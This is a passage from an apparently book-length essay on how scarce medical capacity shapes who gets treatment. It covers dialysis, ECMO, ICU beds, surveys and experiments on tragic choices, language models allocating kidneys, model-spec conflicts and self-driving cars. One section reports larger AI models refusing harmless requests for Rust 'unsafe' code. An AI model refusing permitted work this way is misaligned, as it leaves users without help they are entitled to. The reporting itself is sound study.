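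In a natural experiment, something unrelated to patients' health determines how much treatment is available to them, such as a date in a law or whether a bed is free that afternoon. If the patients with more treatment available are otherwise like those with less, any later difference between the groups is probably due to capacity. The groups are rarely quite alike, though, and most of these studies' weaknesses come from that.

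### Medicare before and after July 1973

When Medicare began covering kidney failure on 1 July 1973, people aged 65 and over already had Medicare. The law therefore changed a great deal for a kidney patient of 63 and much less for one of 67. Andersen (2018), in *Effects of Medicare Coverage for the Chronically Ill on Health Insurance, Utilization*, uses this difference in a calculation with three comparisons:

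effect = (change for under-65s with kidney disease − change for over-65s with kidney disease) − (the same difference among people without kidney disease).

The last term removes the effect of anything that affected all people under 65, such as a recession. But the same law gave Medicare to people with long-term disabilities, so some people without kidney disease also gained coverage, which makes the estimated effect too small. Andersen therefore repeated the calculation with kidney patients alone and generally got somewhat larger effects.

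Among people with kidney disease who were close to 65, the share with any health insurance rose by 23 to 30 percentage points, and visits to doctors rose by 18 to 35 per cent. The insurance result is shaky because the survey covered 371,181 people but only 1,644 with kidney disease in the relevant age range, and Andersen found no overall rise unless he allowed for trends with age. By his figures, more people also gained Medicare than the kidney programme enrolled. He attributes this to the survey's loose definition of kidney disease, but people with milder disease couldn't qualify through the kidney provision, so part of the increase must reflect disability coverage or chance.

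Andersen measured deaths using death certificates for white Americans, because the recorded ages of other groups were unreliable. Kidney deaths among people aged 45 to 64 fell by about 7 per cent, or between 180 and 390 a year, after allowing for age trends. Without that allowance, the estimated fall was about 30 per cent, which Andersen finds implausibly large. Deaths also fell by about 7 per cent relative to other rich countries, although the American decline may have started before 1973.

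A few hundred deaths a year is a small number for a programme that had almost 35,000 patients under 65 by 1978, nearly all of whom would have died without treatment. Perhaps many of them would have found treatment without the law, in which case the usual history gives Congress too much credit. But Andersen's method may also miss deaths the law prevented. Medicare paid for clinics that went on to treat people over 65, and comparing the two age groups can't detect a benefit they shared. Death certificates are another problem. *Life and Death in a Welfare State* (Halper, 1985), a study of British kidney care, reports that doctors often recorded deaths from kidney failure as heart disease, strokes or lung infections.

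States where more people under 65 died of kidney disease in 1971 had more dialysis clinics per person by 1975, even after Andersen adjusted for how many clinics they started with. Transplant programmes did not follow this pattern. Andersen suggests this is because patients will travel far for one operation but not for treatment several times a week. The shortage of donated kidneys is probably another reason.

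Andersen estimates that the programme saved between 2,000 and 14,000 years of life annually. In his main calculation, the years saved were worth $220 million to $670 million at $100,000 each, while the programme spent about $750 million a year on these patients, all in 2015 dollars. It therefore spent $112,000 to $340,000 per year of life saved. Some of his other estimates put the benefits above $1 billion, and if he missed many prevented deaths, the true cost per year of life was lower. These estimates vary too widely to answer Jay Constantine's question of why Congress should put kidney patients ahead of people with cancer.

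### Britain's missing patients

Britain had the same dialysis technology as its neighbours but gave each region of its National Health Service a fixed budget. In 1982 it took on 29.5 new kidney patients per million people, compared with 38 to 47 in France, West Germany and Italy. Halper writes that almost all the patients who went untreated were over 45 or had another disease, such as diabetes. The North West Thames region treated patients at almost three times the rate of Wessex, a gap far too wide for differences in illness to explain.

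UK Kidney History's *Starting and stopping dialysis* describes an acceptance policy that favoured people under 55 with no other illness, a supportive family and the prospect of a job. Patients also needed a referral from their own doctor before a kidney unit could consider them. According to UK Kidney History's *1980s scaling provision*, many family doctors had learned in medical school that kidney failure was fatal, and hospital doctors who knew the old, stricter criteria continued to apply them. No committee turned patients away, and a patient could die because of the shortage without anyone deciding to refuse her treatment.

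The American researchers Henry Aaron and William Schwartz interviewed British doctors for *The Painful Prescription* (1984). They concluded that doctors had come to see budget limits as medical judgements. A family doctor would tell an older patient that nothing could be done except to keep him comfortable, and might well believe it.

If they were right, estimates of how many people were "suitable" for dialysis should have depended on how many places there were. They did vary. *End Stage Renal* (1980), from the Office of Health Economics in London, shows how the number grows as the definition widens, and Halper adds the figure American specialists usually gave.

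| Who counts | New patients per million people per year |
|---|---|
| British rule of thumb: aged 5 to 60, no complicating disease | 40 |
| Everyone under 60, whatever their other diseases | 45–50 |
| American specialists' usual estimate, early 1980s | 100 |
| Everyone, however old or frail | 150 |
| *Actually started treatment, Britain, 1982* | 29.5 |
| *Actually started treatment, United States, 1989* | about 164 |

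Britain supplied less treatment than patients needed, even by the narrowest definition of need. The 1978 budget paid for 400 extra machines, but Laing (1978), in *Renal Failure*, still expected the country to accept only 20 to 25 new patients per million people.

American doctors also started with a narrow definition. In 1967 a federal committee estimated that about one in five people with kidney failure was medically suitable for treatment, most of them under 54, according to *History of Medicine* (2012). In 1989, with Medicare paying, Americans were starting dialysis or receiving transplants at a higher rate than the British estimate for all patients, including the frail.

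Shortage can't explain all of this change. Dialysis became easier for older patients to tolerate, diabetes became more common, and American clinics earned money from every patient they accepted. Halper's British interviewees told stories of Americans dialysing senile patients with advanced cancer, and some of the extra American patients probably gained little. But medical progress can't explain why British doctors considered a 58-year-old unsuitable when French and German doctors would have treated him that same year. The Mackinac Center, an American think tank that opposes government-run health care, cites figures from the late 1970s in which 35 per cent of British dialysis centres refused patients over 55, compared with 22 per cent across Europe.

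The British record is therefore a reason to be cautious about the case histories. Seattle became famous because its committee knew it was choosing between patients. When a shortage instead shapes doctors' judgment of who can benefit from treatment, just as many people may die, but hardly anyone experiences a tragic choice, and a historian looking for dilemmas would find few.

### 148 places in Cape Town

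Groote Schuur Hospital, a state hospital in Cape Town, had 148 places for patients with permanent kidney failure, plus four for people with hepatitis B. *Disparities in dialysis allocation* (Kilonzo, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reviewed all 564 patients whom doctors presented to the hospital's selection committee between 2008 and 2012. Their average age was 39. The committee turned down 304 of them, or 54 per cent.

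Guidelines introduced in 2010 sorted patients by whether they could receive a transplant. The hospital would always give dialysis to the best transplant candidates, never to people for whom a transplant was inadvisable, and to those in between if there was a place. Kilonzo and colleagues applied these categories to all five years and found 72 patients in the top group, 212 in the middle and 280 at the bottom. Of the middle group, 58 did not get dialysis because the hospital had no room. Nearly five times as many people were ineligible under the rules as were eligible but lacked a place, although the rules existed only because places were scarce.

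There was a good reason to insist on transplants. The committee accepted about 52 patients a year, so if the places were always full, each patient used one for an average of just under three years (148 ÷ 52 ≈ 2.8). Had patients stayed for ten years, as Scribner assumed in Seattle, the hospital could have accepted only about fifteen a year. Some accepted patients never started treatment, so the average stay was probably longer than three years, but the hospital could still treat many more people by choosing those who would later leave for a transplant.

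South Africa's Constitutional Court accepted a similar argument in *Soobramoney v Minister of Health* (1997). Thiagraj Soobramoney, a 41-year-old man with diabetes and heart disease, had paid for private dialysis until his money ran out. A state hospital in Durban then refused to treat him because his heart disease ruled out a transplant. He invoked his constitutional rights to life and emergency treatment. Shortly before he died, the court held that dialysis for a chronic illness was not emergency treatment, and that the state owed people health care only within its available resources. The judges upheld the hospital's rule for choosing patients and left the dialysis budget to politicians.

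The Cape Town committee also considered patients' circumstances. After adjustment for other factors, unemployed people had about a third of the odds of acceptance of other people, and people with a poor report from the social worker had about an eighth of the odds of those without one. Unemployed people may have fared worse partly because patients had to show they could pay for regular transport to the unit. Race made no clear difference, whereas an earlier study of another hospital in the province had found that selection favoured white patients. The audit doesn't cover people whom doctors never presented to the committee, including anyone over 60 and diabetics over 50, so the true refusal rate was higher than 54 per cent.

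A change in the rules about HIV comes closest to an experiment. The hospital used to exclude nearly everyone with HIV because doctors thought transplants were too dangerous for them. After a transplant programme for HIV-positive patients began in 2009, new guidelines made people eligible if their infection was under control. Doctors presented eight HIV-positive patients in 2008 and 2009, and 38 in 2011 and 2012. The proportion of accepted patients who had HIV rose from 2 to 14 per cent. At another programme in the province, where doctors had little experience of such transplants, HIV cut a patient's odds of acceptance by 95 per cent, according to *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness*.

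This is much like the step in the earlier model where doctors learn to treat Cara but have no extra machine. A medical advance gave a new group a claim, and doctors who had seen no point in referring them began to do so. The committee accepted about the same proportion of all candidates, 48 per cent before the new guidelines and 46 per cent after. If the places were already full, some HIV-positive patients lived because they received places that would otherwise have gone to others.

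### Whether a bed is free

Intensive care offers cleaner comparisons because the number of free beds changes from hour to hour. Between January and August 2021, hospitals referred 240 patients with COVID-19 to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. Whitney Gannon and colleagues (2022) followed the 90 medically eligible patients, whose median age was 40. Doctors judged eligibility before checking whether a place was available, and they found places for 35 of the 90.

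Of the 35 patients with a place, 15 died in hospital (43 per cent), while 49 of the 55 without one died (89 per cent), Vanderbilt Health reports. If the second group had died at the first group's rate, about 25 more people would have lived. According to CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, the two groups were similar when their hospitals referred them, and Vanderbilt kept no waiting list because patients were eligible only briefly. Who got a place therefore depended on chance timing, roughly as in a lottery.

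The gap probably overstates ECMO's effect. Patients who got an ECMO place also moved to a specialist centre, and a region with no free ECMO beds was presumably short of nurses and doctors too. Gannon acknowledges that it is hard to know how much of the difference came from ECMO. After adjustment, her patients with a place died at about a quarter of the rate of those without. *ECMO is associated with decreased hospital mortality in COVID-19 ARDS*, which used hospital records to imitate a trial with 222 patients, reports a death rate a little over half that of the comparison group.

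*Venovenous extracorporeal membrane oxygenation in patients with acute covid-19 associated respiratory failure* (Urner, Barnett and colleagues, 2022) estimated that using ECMO whenever a patient's oxygen fell very low would have cut deaths among 7,345 patients in 30 countries from 33 to 26 per cent. The effect is smaller than Gannon's partly because many of those patients never became ill enough to need ECMO. The benefit to those who did must have been considerably larger than seven percentage points. A shortage of ECMO places almost certainly killed people in Tennessee, though perhaps fewer than 25 of these 55.

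It is much less clear that a shortage of ordinary intensive care beds killed anyone in Calgary. Stelfox and colleagues (2012) studied 3,494 patients at three hospitals there. Each patient had suddenly worsened on a general ward, and staff had called an emergency team. The table compares times when intensive care had no free beds with times when it had more than two. Its figures come from *Does space make waste?* (Mery and Kahn, 2013), a commentary on the study.

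| | No free beds | More than two free beds |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to intensive care within two hours | 11.6% | 21.4% |
| Had a breathing tube inserted | 4.4% | 10.1% |
| Goal of care changed to comfort | 14.9% | 8.5% |

Between 32 and 34 per cent of patients died in hospital, however many beds were free. Mery and Kahn infer that for some patients intensive care only delays death. That is plausible, but the study couldn't have detected a moderate benefit. About ten fewer patients in a hundred went to intensive care when it was full. If prompt admission would have saved one in five of them, the death rate would have risen by only two percentage points, about the same as the variation in the results. When beds were plentiful, the sickest patients may also have gone to intensive care without needing the emergency team, so the groups may have differed slightly.

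The change in the goals of care is the more disturbing result. Doctors were almost twice as likely to switch a patient to comfort care when the unit had no empty beds, though a patient's wishes and prospects don't depend on how many beds are empty. Perhaps a full unit led doctors to have an honest conversation that was overdue. Or perhaps they described a shortage to families as a medical judgement, as Aaron and Schwartz thought British doctors did with dialysis. The study didn't record what doctors told families, so we can't tell which explanation is right. If the first is right, spare capacity has a drawback, because it lets doctors postpone asking whether more treatment would help.

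Doctors who run ECMO programmes admit that capacity influences which patients they accept. *Clinician Perspectives on the Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Decision-Making Process* (Soled, Kruser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 clinicians from nine countries. One had funding for about twenty patients a year and said, "That shapes who we say yes to." Another said their unit sometimes accepted doubtful cases because it had been quiet. Age limits normally ranged from 60 to 80, but one clinician's unit lowered its limit to 50 during surges. These are recollections from a small group, but they fit what happened in Calgary.

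Some of the patients who fill new beds benefit greatly. *Trends in Severity of Illness on ICU Admission and Mortality* notes that hospitals with more intensive care beds admit more very elderly people. It cites a European study in which admitting more of these patients improved their survival, especially among those whom doctors had previously considered not sick enough to admit. The shortage of beds had hidden those patients' need for intensive care, even from their doctors.

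### Technology and the growth of health spending

Health spending rises faster than ageing, incomes and prices can explain, as we would expect if new treatments keep bringing in new patients. Economists can't directly measure how technology affects a whole country's spending, so they estimate how much of the growth comes from other causes, such as wider insurance, and attribute most of the remainder to technology.

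In *Medical Care Costs* (1992), the economist Joseph Newhouse concluded that causes other than technology explained less than half of the growth in American health spending since 1940. In *Income, Insurance, and Technology* (2009), Smith, Newhouse and Freeland put technology's share lower, at 27 to 48 per cent of growth between 1960 and 2007. They gave more weight to the way rising incomes and wider insurance encourage hospitals to adopt new treatments. Subtraction cannot neatly divide this joint effect. For example, the dialysis clinics that opened after 1973 needed both Scribner's shunt and Medicare's money, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of them to each.

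These totals are weak evidence of induced demand. Spending can rise because the same patients receive more expensive care or because more patients receive care, and only an increase in patients could be induced demand. The cost of dialysis fairly clearly grew because more patients were treated, not because sessions became more expensive. But even there, we can't tell from the total whether the additional patients would previously have died unnoticed or stood to gain very little from treatment.

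Amitabh Chandra and Jonathan Skinner tried to separate these possibilities in *Technology Growth and Expenditure Growth in Health Care* (2012). HIV drugs help nearly everyone who takes them. Stents, which hold open blocked arteries, help some heart patients a great deal and others little, and the value of extra days in intensive care for chronically ill people is uncertain. Chandra and Skinner argue that American health spending has grown so much largely because insurers will pay for treatments like stents and intensive care even when the benefit is small or unknown.

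Spending is also a skewed measure of how technology affects shortages, because it gives more weight to treatments that stay expensive. Dialysis adds to the total every year a patient lives, while penicillin soon became so cheap that it barely appears.

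## Experiments and surveys: how people and AI models judge hard choices

Officials who refuse to pay for a treatment have to think about how the refusal will look. Tetlock and colleagues measured how people judge such decisions, using a story about Robert, a hospital director, and Johnny, a boy who needs a liver.

Each of 228 people read one of eight versions. In half of them Robert faced a tragic choice between two boys who needed the same liver, and in the other half a taboo choice between saving one boy and saving a million dollars. The versions also varied in whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and made it only after long thought, and in whether he saved Johnny. Readers rated the decision on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged several of the ratings, such as how foolish, unfair and disgusting it was, into an outrage score.

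| What Robert did | Johnny or another boy | Johnny or a million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny | 3.72 | 2.45 |
| Did not save Johnny | 3.81 | 5.41 |
| Decided quickly and easily | 4.37 | 3.23 |
| Decided slowly and with difficulty | 3.18 | 4.48 |

When Robert had to choose between saving two boys, readers cared little which one he saved and thought better of him for agonising. When he had to choose between saving a boy, Johnny, and saving a million dollars, they wanted him to save Johnny without hesitating. Their outrage averaged 1.51, the lowest score of all, when he saved Johnny at once, and about 3.4 when he did so after long thought.

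Tetlock and colleagues explain this by saying people think a life must not be compared with money at all, so even weighing the two is an offence. A simpler explanation that also fits is that anyone who thinks a child's life is obviously worth more than new equipment will distrust a director who is slow to see it. Robert's slow decisions were also his difficult ones, so the experiment can't separate these explanations or show whether readers minded the time he took or his doubts.

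On either explanation, Robert would face a new problem if hospitals could buy more capacity. Suppose a company learned to grow livers for a million dollars each. Both boys could live if the hospital paid, which would be a great improvement. But Robert would now be choosing between a life and money, and observers would think less of him for deliberating carefully. He would have a reason to deliberate in private and present a refusal as a medical judgement, as British doctors seem to have done with dialysis. This is an inference, since the experiment tested how observers react, not what directors do. There are also exceptions, such as Britain's medical guidance body, which publishes roughly how much it will pay for an extra year of healthy life and has survived decades of complaints.

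Some people don't mind such comparisons. In a companion experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about buying and selling things such as organs, votes and the right to adopt a child. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but the twelve libertarians were barely annoyed.

Other research suggests that people do resist such tradeoffs, but less firmly than their outrage implies. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked people to think of counterexamples to their own claims that something was too important to trade for anything else, which had some effect on those claims. In April and May 2020, Lesschaeve, Glaurdić and Mochtak, in *Health Versus Wealth During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed more than 7,000 people in Southeast Europe about lockdowns. Respondents generally favoured saving lives even at a steep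 economic cost, but were more willing to accept deaths to protect the economy when the survey emphasized how unequally lockdowns affected people. Filippin and Mantovani (2025), in *Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs*, had people in Italy, Britain and the United States choose between deaths and job losses, and used their choices to estimate how they valued each.

These surveys concern policies that affect strangers, so none of them directly tests Robert's situation. People may resist the comparison most when they can picture the child and somebody could simply pay.

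### Who should get the ventilator or the kidney

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias in resource allocation during the COVID-19 crisis* (Huang et al., 2021) reports two online experiments, with 414 and 1,276 people, on whether the last ventilator should go to an older or a younger patient. In both, older participants tended to oppose favouring the younger patient, but those who first had to imagine that they were equally likely to be either patient favoured the younger one too.

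The exercise makes it harder to favour one's own age group, but it doesn't settle the moral question. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient can expect more years of life if the younger one gets the ventilator. A person who thinks hospitals should treat patients in order of arrival could reasonably object that the exercise turns a question about fairness into a bet.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) built public preferences into software for paired kidney exchanges. They first asked 100 people what a kidney policy morally ought to consider. Age came up 80 times, behaviour that affects health 53 times, general health 44 times, and dependants 18 times. The instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients in all 28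 possible pairs.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Once a month | None | 94% |
| 30 | Once a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 63% |
| 70 | Once a month | None | 56% |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% |
| 70 | Once a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 24% |
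| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% |

People counted heavy drinking against a patient more than they counted cancer. They may have blamed drinkers, or worried that drinkers would not look after the kidney.

The researchers turned these choices into scores. If two patients have scores *p* and *q*, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first is *p* / (*p* + *q*). The most popular patient scored 1 and the second most popular scored 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81 per cent of people would prefer the most popular patient. A score about four times as high doesn't mean that people think that patient's life is worth four times as much.

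The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to choose between plans that reach that number. Freedman and colleagues thought it would be wrong to use the scores to give up two transplants for one that people like better, because nobody in the survey had judged that kind of choice.

In simulations of five years of exchanges, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, the most popular kind of patient found one nearly twice as often as the least popular. Nearly all of this difference was among patients who are hard to match, such as those with blood type O. Other patients had good chances under either system, so the public's moral preferences affected who got a kidney mainly where suitable kidneys were scarce.

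Freedman and colleagues present this as a demonstration and don't recommend using their scores for real patients. Doctors and patients would need a say, and some preferences may be unfair even if they are popular, as the Seattle committee's preference for churchgoers would have been if a survey had supported it.

Groups also disagree. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which kidney specialists preferred to consider patients' health and leave social questions to policymakers. It also cites a survey in which ethicists, health professionals and the public favoured different organ allocation policies.

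### When people answer the same question twice

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, repeating the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When one patient had the better claim on almost every count, people nearly always gave the same answer. On controversial cases, they gave a different answer from their usual one 10 to 18 per cent of the time, on average. In one controversial case, answers split 53 to 47 between a patient who would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, and a patient who would gain twenty years, had no dependants and had waited three. The two also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work.

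Public opinion as a whole could still be steady if individual changes of mind cancel out, which the researchers didn't measure. But these changes are a problem for anyone who wants a machine to follow a particular person's values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar instability among 404 people and looked for its causes. Some participants came to consider fewer facts about each patient, while others' choices seemed to vary at random. A designer would want to respect changes that came from reflection and ignore those that came from tiredness, but can't tell them apart from a list of choices.

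In 2025, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty Americans about who should get a kidney. The interviews show that a list of relevant facts also leaves out how people weigh them. Many models of moral choice give each fact a fixed weight and add up the results, so a patient with two children gets twice as much credit for them as a patient with one. One participant rejected this because she thought losing a parent was an enormous loss whether a patient had one child or two. She considered only whether a patient had any dependants. Others thought that time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, when the risk of dying on dialysis becomes serious. Four of the twenty changed their minds about what mattered while explaining it.

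One participant chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Training a model on her choice alone would leave out her regret. Another participant liked the idea of letting a computer decide so that he wouldn't have to feel guilty. That might spare him some distress, but it wouldn't cancel any claim the losing patient has on anyone. Most participants thought AI could help, and seventeen wanted it used cautiously.

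Nobody in these surveys had to face the family of the patient they didn't choose, and Tetlock and colleagues warn that people's actual choices may contradict the values they profess. The questions also fix the options, so someone choosing between two patients for one ventilator can't suggest recruiting students to ventilate patients by hand, as the Copenhagen hospital did. These surveys can therefore show what people think should happen in a shortage, but not whether they would have found a way to overcome it.

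### Language models as allocators

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave kidney choices from earlier surveys, including Freedman's eight patients, to AI language models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models nearly always agreed with people when one patient was better on every count, but differed when the considerations conflicted. People generally favoured the young, but they chose some older patients over young ones who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, while most people chose those with more.

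A rule that always puts one factor first is easy to predict, but it lets a small difference in that factor outweigh any difference in the others. A model that always favours the younger patient could give a kidney to a 49-year-old rather than a 50-year-old who would benefit far more.

The models' answers also varied less than people's. In one set of fourteen choices, 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of each model's answers. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the human answers came from many people, while each model answered the same questions sixty times. Individuals are fairly consistent too. In the larger of Boerstler's two studies, people departed from their usual answer about 1 per cent of the time on easy cases and 13 per cent on hard ones. If nine of the fourteen choices were easy and five hard, one person would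 do so about 5 per cent of the time, close to the rate for the most variable models.

The difference would matter more if many hospitals relied on the same model. Doctors disagree, so if one ranks a patient low, another may rank her higher, but a shared model would rank her low at every hospital that used it.

When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of tossing a coin, people used it regularly and the models hardly ever did. Offering other ways to avoid choosing, such as asking for more information, had little effect on most models. The difference in coin tossing matters morally because a lottery is one of the serious answers to a tragic choice. A model that never uses a lottery always favors one patient, even when people think the patients' claims are equal.

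Training helped the models predict which option people chose, but did little to help them predict when people were unsure enough to toss a coin. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, and the best one then predicted 77 per cent of people's choices, up from 58 per cent. A decision tree, a much simpler program, did about as well. When the training data included coin tosses, the models began to choose them, but mostly in cases where the person had made a decision. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

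Models released since then may choose differently. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports the results of psychological tests, some of them about morality, given to newer models in English and Chinese. The models' profiles changed with the language, least for GPT-5.4 and more for others such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. The tests didn't involve allocating anything, but if models' decisions about patients also change with the language, a patient's chance of getting a kidney could depend on which language her doctor uses to describe her.

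### Conflicts between written rules

Most conflicts that language models face are less dramatic, and some come from the rules companies write for them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and used AI models to write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also added versions in which the user pushes for one side. One user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that cloud computing will definitely halve its costs, with no caveats. Another wants an exciting story about fourteen-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson.

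Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. An AI system then scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed widely in more than 70,000. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these numbers don't show how often ordinary users run into such conflicts. Few of the requests posed tragic choices, because a model could usually answer without wronging anyone, for example by insisting on a caveat about cloud computing.

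Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the detailed rules OpenAI had published, using three AI models as judges. The judges found that all five answers broke the rules in 0.7 per cent of scenarios where the five models largely agreed, and in 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five very different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules probably leave no acceptable answer. In one example, OpenAI's rules required models to assume that users mean well and also to avoid helping with anything dangerous. These requirements conflict when a user asks for risky information that a researcher might need.

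In other cases the rules were too vague. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others just refused, and the judges accepted both kinds of answer.

The argument is plausible, but the judges were not very reliable. Any two of them agreed only 68 to 77 per cent of the time, and one of the three, OpenAI's o3, was also among the models being tested. Five models from one company may also share a fault unrelated to the company's rules.

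Some of the conflicts were imaginary, and greater capability doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise this. When a user asked for code with "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the Rust programming language, several larger models refused, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra safety training can make larger models refuse too broadly.

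A company can fix vague or contradictory rules by rewriting them, but even clear rules leave a user's intention uncertain. Someone who wants to know how much current will ignite a firework may be planning a display or building a bomb. OpenAI used to train its models to either answer fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intention. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes a different method, which the company used for GPT-5. The model is trained to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, whoever is asking. It might explain the general principles and safety standards but leave out exact instructions, or decline and suggest something else.

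In OpenAI's tests, the new method made the model safer on ambiguous requests and more helpful overall, and its remaining mistakes were less serious. The earlier choice between answering and refusing left out a large range of partial answers, many of which were better for both safety and helpfulness. This solution works for information because part of an answer can still be useful, but a kidney can't be divided between two patients.

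Even so, some conflict remains. A professional who needs the exact current for her fireworks display gets a less useful answer because someone else might misuse that figure, and general principles may still give a bomb-maker some help.

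## Observation: choices created by AI systems now in use

For years, philosophers and journalists expected self-driving cars to create real cases of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The philosopher Patrick Lin imagined a car that could swerve into either an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old woman, and would kill both if it went straight. A human driver would have no time to think, but the engineers who write a car's software have years, so they seemed to face a tragic tradeoff that nobody had faced before.

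Many engineers thought the trolley problem was the wrong worry for self-driving cars. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) quotes Andrew Chatham of Google, who said his team's cars had never had to choose between hitting a pushchair and hitting a grandmother. He said a car in that position had usually made a mistake a few seconds earlier, and that the answer was almost always to "slam on the brakes". *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) likewise argues that safer cars solve the problem, in a sense, by making it rarer.

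In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Davnall (2019) gives physical reasons for braking in a straight line rather than swerving. Tyres have limited grip, and swerving uses some of the grip the car needs to slow down. If an obstacle is too close for the car to stop, the swerve has to be sharp, and the car may skid into somebody else. Braking in a straight line is more predictable and slows the car before impact.

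Suppose a pedestrian steps out twelve metres ahead of a car doing 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road. A human driver who needs a second to react covers fourteen metres in that time and hits him at full speed. A car whose software starts braking within two metres has ten metres left to slow down, and hits him at about 21 kilometres an hour, which most people survive. The impact speed is √(v² − 2ad), where v is the initial speed (13.9 metres per second), a is the braking (about 8 metres per second squared) and d is the braking distance. If he steps out fifteen metres ahead, the same car stops in time, so there is no choice to make.

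Davnall's argument covers only collisions that don't involve a second vehicle. It also depends on the limits of today's sensors, which can't reliably distinguish an eight-year-old from an eighty-year-old or predict who will jump clear. Greater capability could therefore bring back a dilemma that better brakes had made rare. If sensors improve enough, designers will have to decide whether to use such information, as transplant officials did once they could forecast survival.

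### Fewer crashes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo estimates that people driving the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. Even if all three of Waymo's crashes had involved a choice between victims, that would be one such choice per 90 million miles, a distance that would take an average American driver more than 6,000 years to cover.

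The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, also studied the cars in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that driverless Waymo cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers.

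| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271 million | 50 million |
| Injury crashes, compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with pedestrians (human drivers, same distance) | 7 (93) | 1 (about 4) |
| Crashes with cyclists (human drivers, same distance) | 9 (65) | 3 (2 or 3) |

Waymo's pedestrian and cyclist figures include only crashes with injuries, while the independent study's also include crashes where nobody was hurt. The two sources agree closely on injuries overall, which is reassuring, although both rely on mileage that Waymo reports. The independent study's pedestrian and cyclist numbers are too small to support a conclusion. About half the Waymo cars in that study's crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, but empty seats can't explain a fall in injuries to people outside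 the car.

A car that brakes hard might pass its risk to the driver behind. Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo reports were rear-end collisions. But Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars about 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended cars with human drivers. That estimate rests on thirteen crashes, and the true difference could be close to zero. Still, there is no sign that braking has simply shifted the harm to the driver behind.

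Total harm could rise even as each mile gets safer. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel the benefit. At their crash rates, robotaxis would have to drive about three times as many miles as the human drivers they replaced to have as many crashes, and about five times as many to have as many injury crashes. Such an increase in driving seems unlikely, at least in the near future.

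### Who bears the remaining risk

Even if vehicles crash less often, there is still a question of who is exposed to the remaining crashes. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) ask who is put at what risk instead of who should die. Their software considers many possible paths and calculates each person's risk on each path by multiplying the chance of a collision by the harm it would do. It then compares the paths using several ethical principles, which can favor different paths.

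In a hypothetical case, a car could pass a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The invented figures below give each person's risk in arbitrary units.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Pass close to the lorry | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
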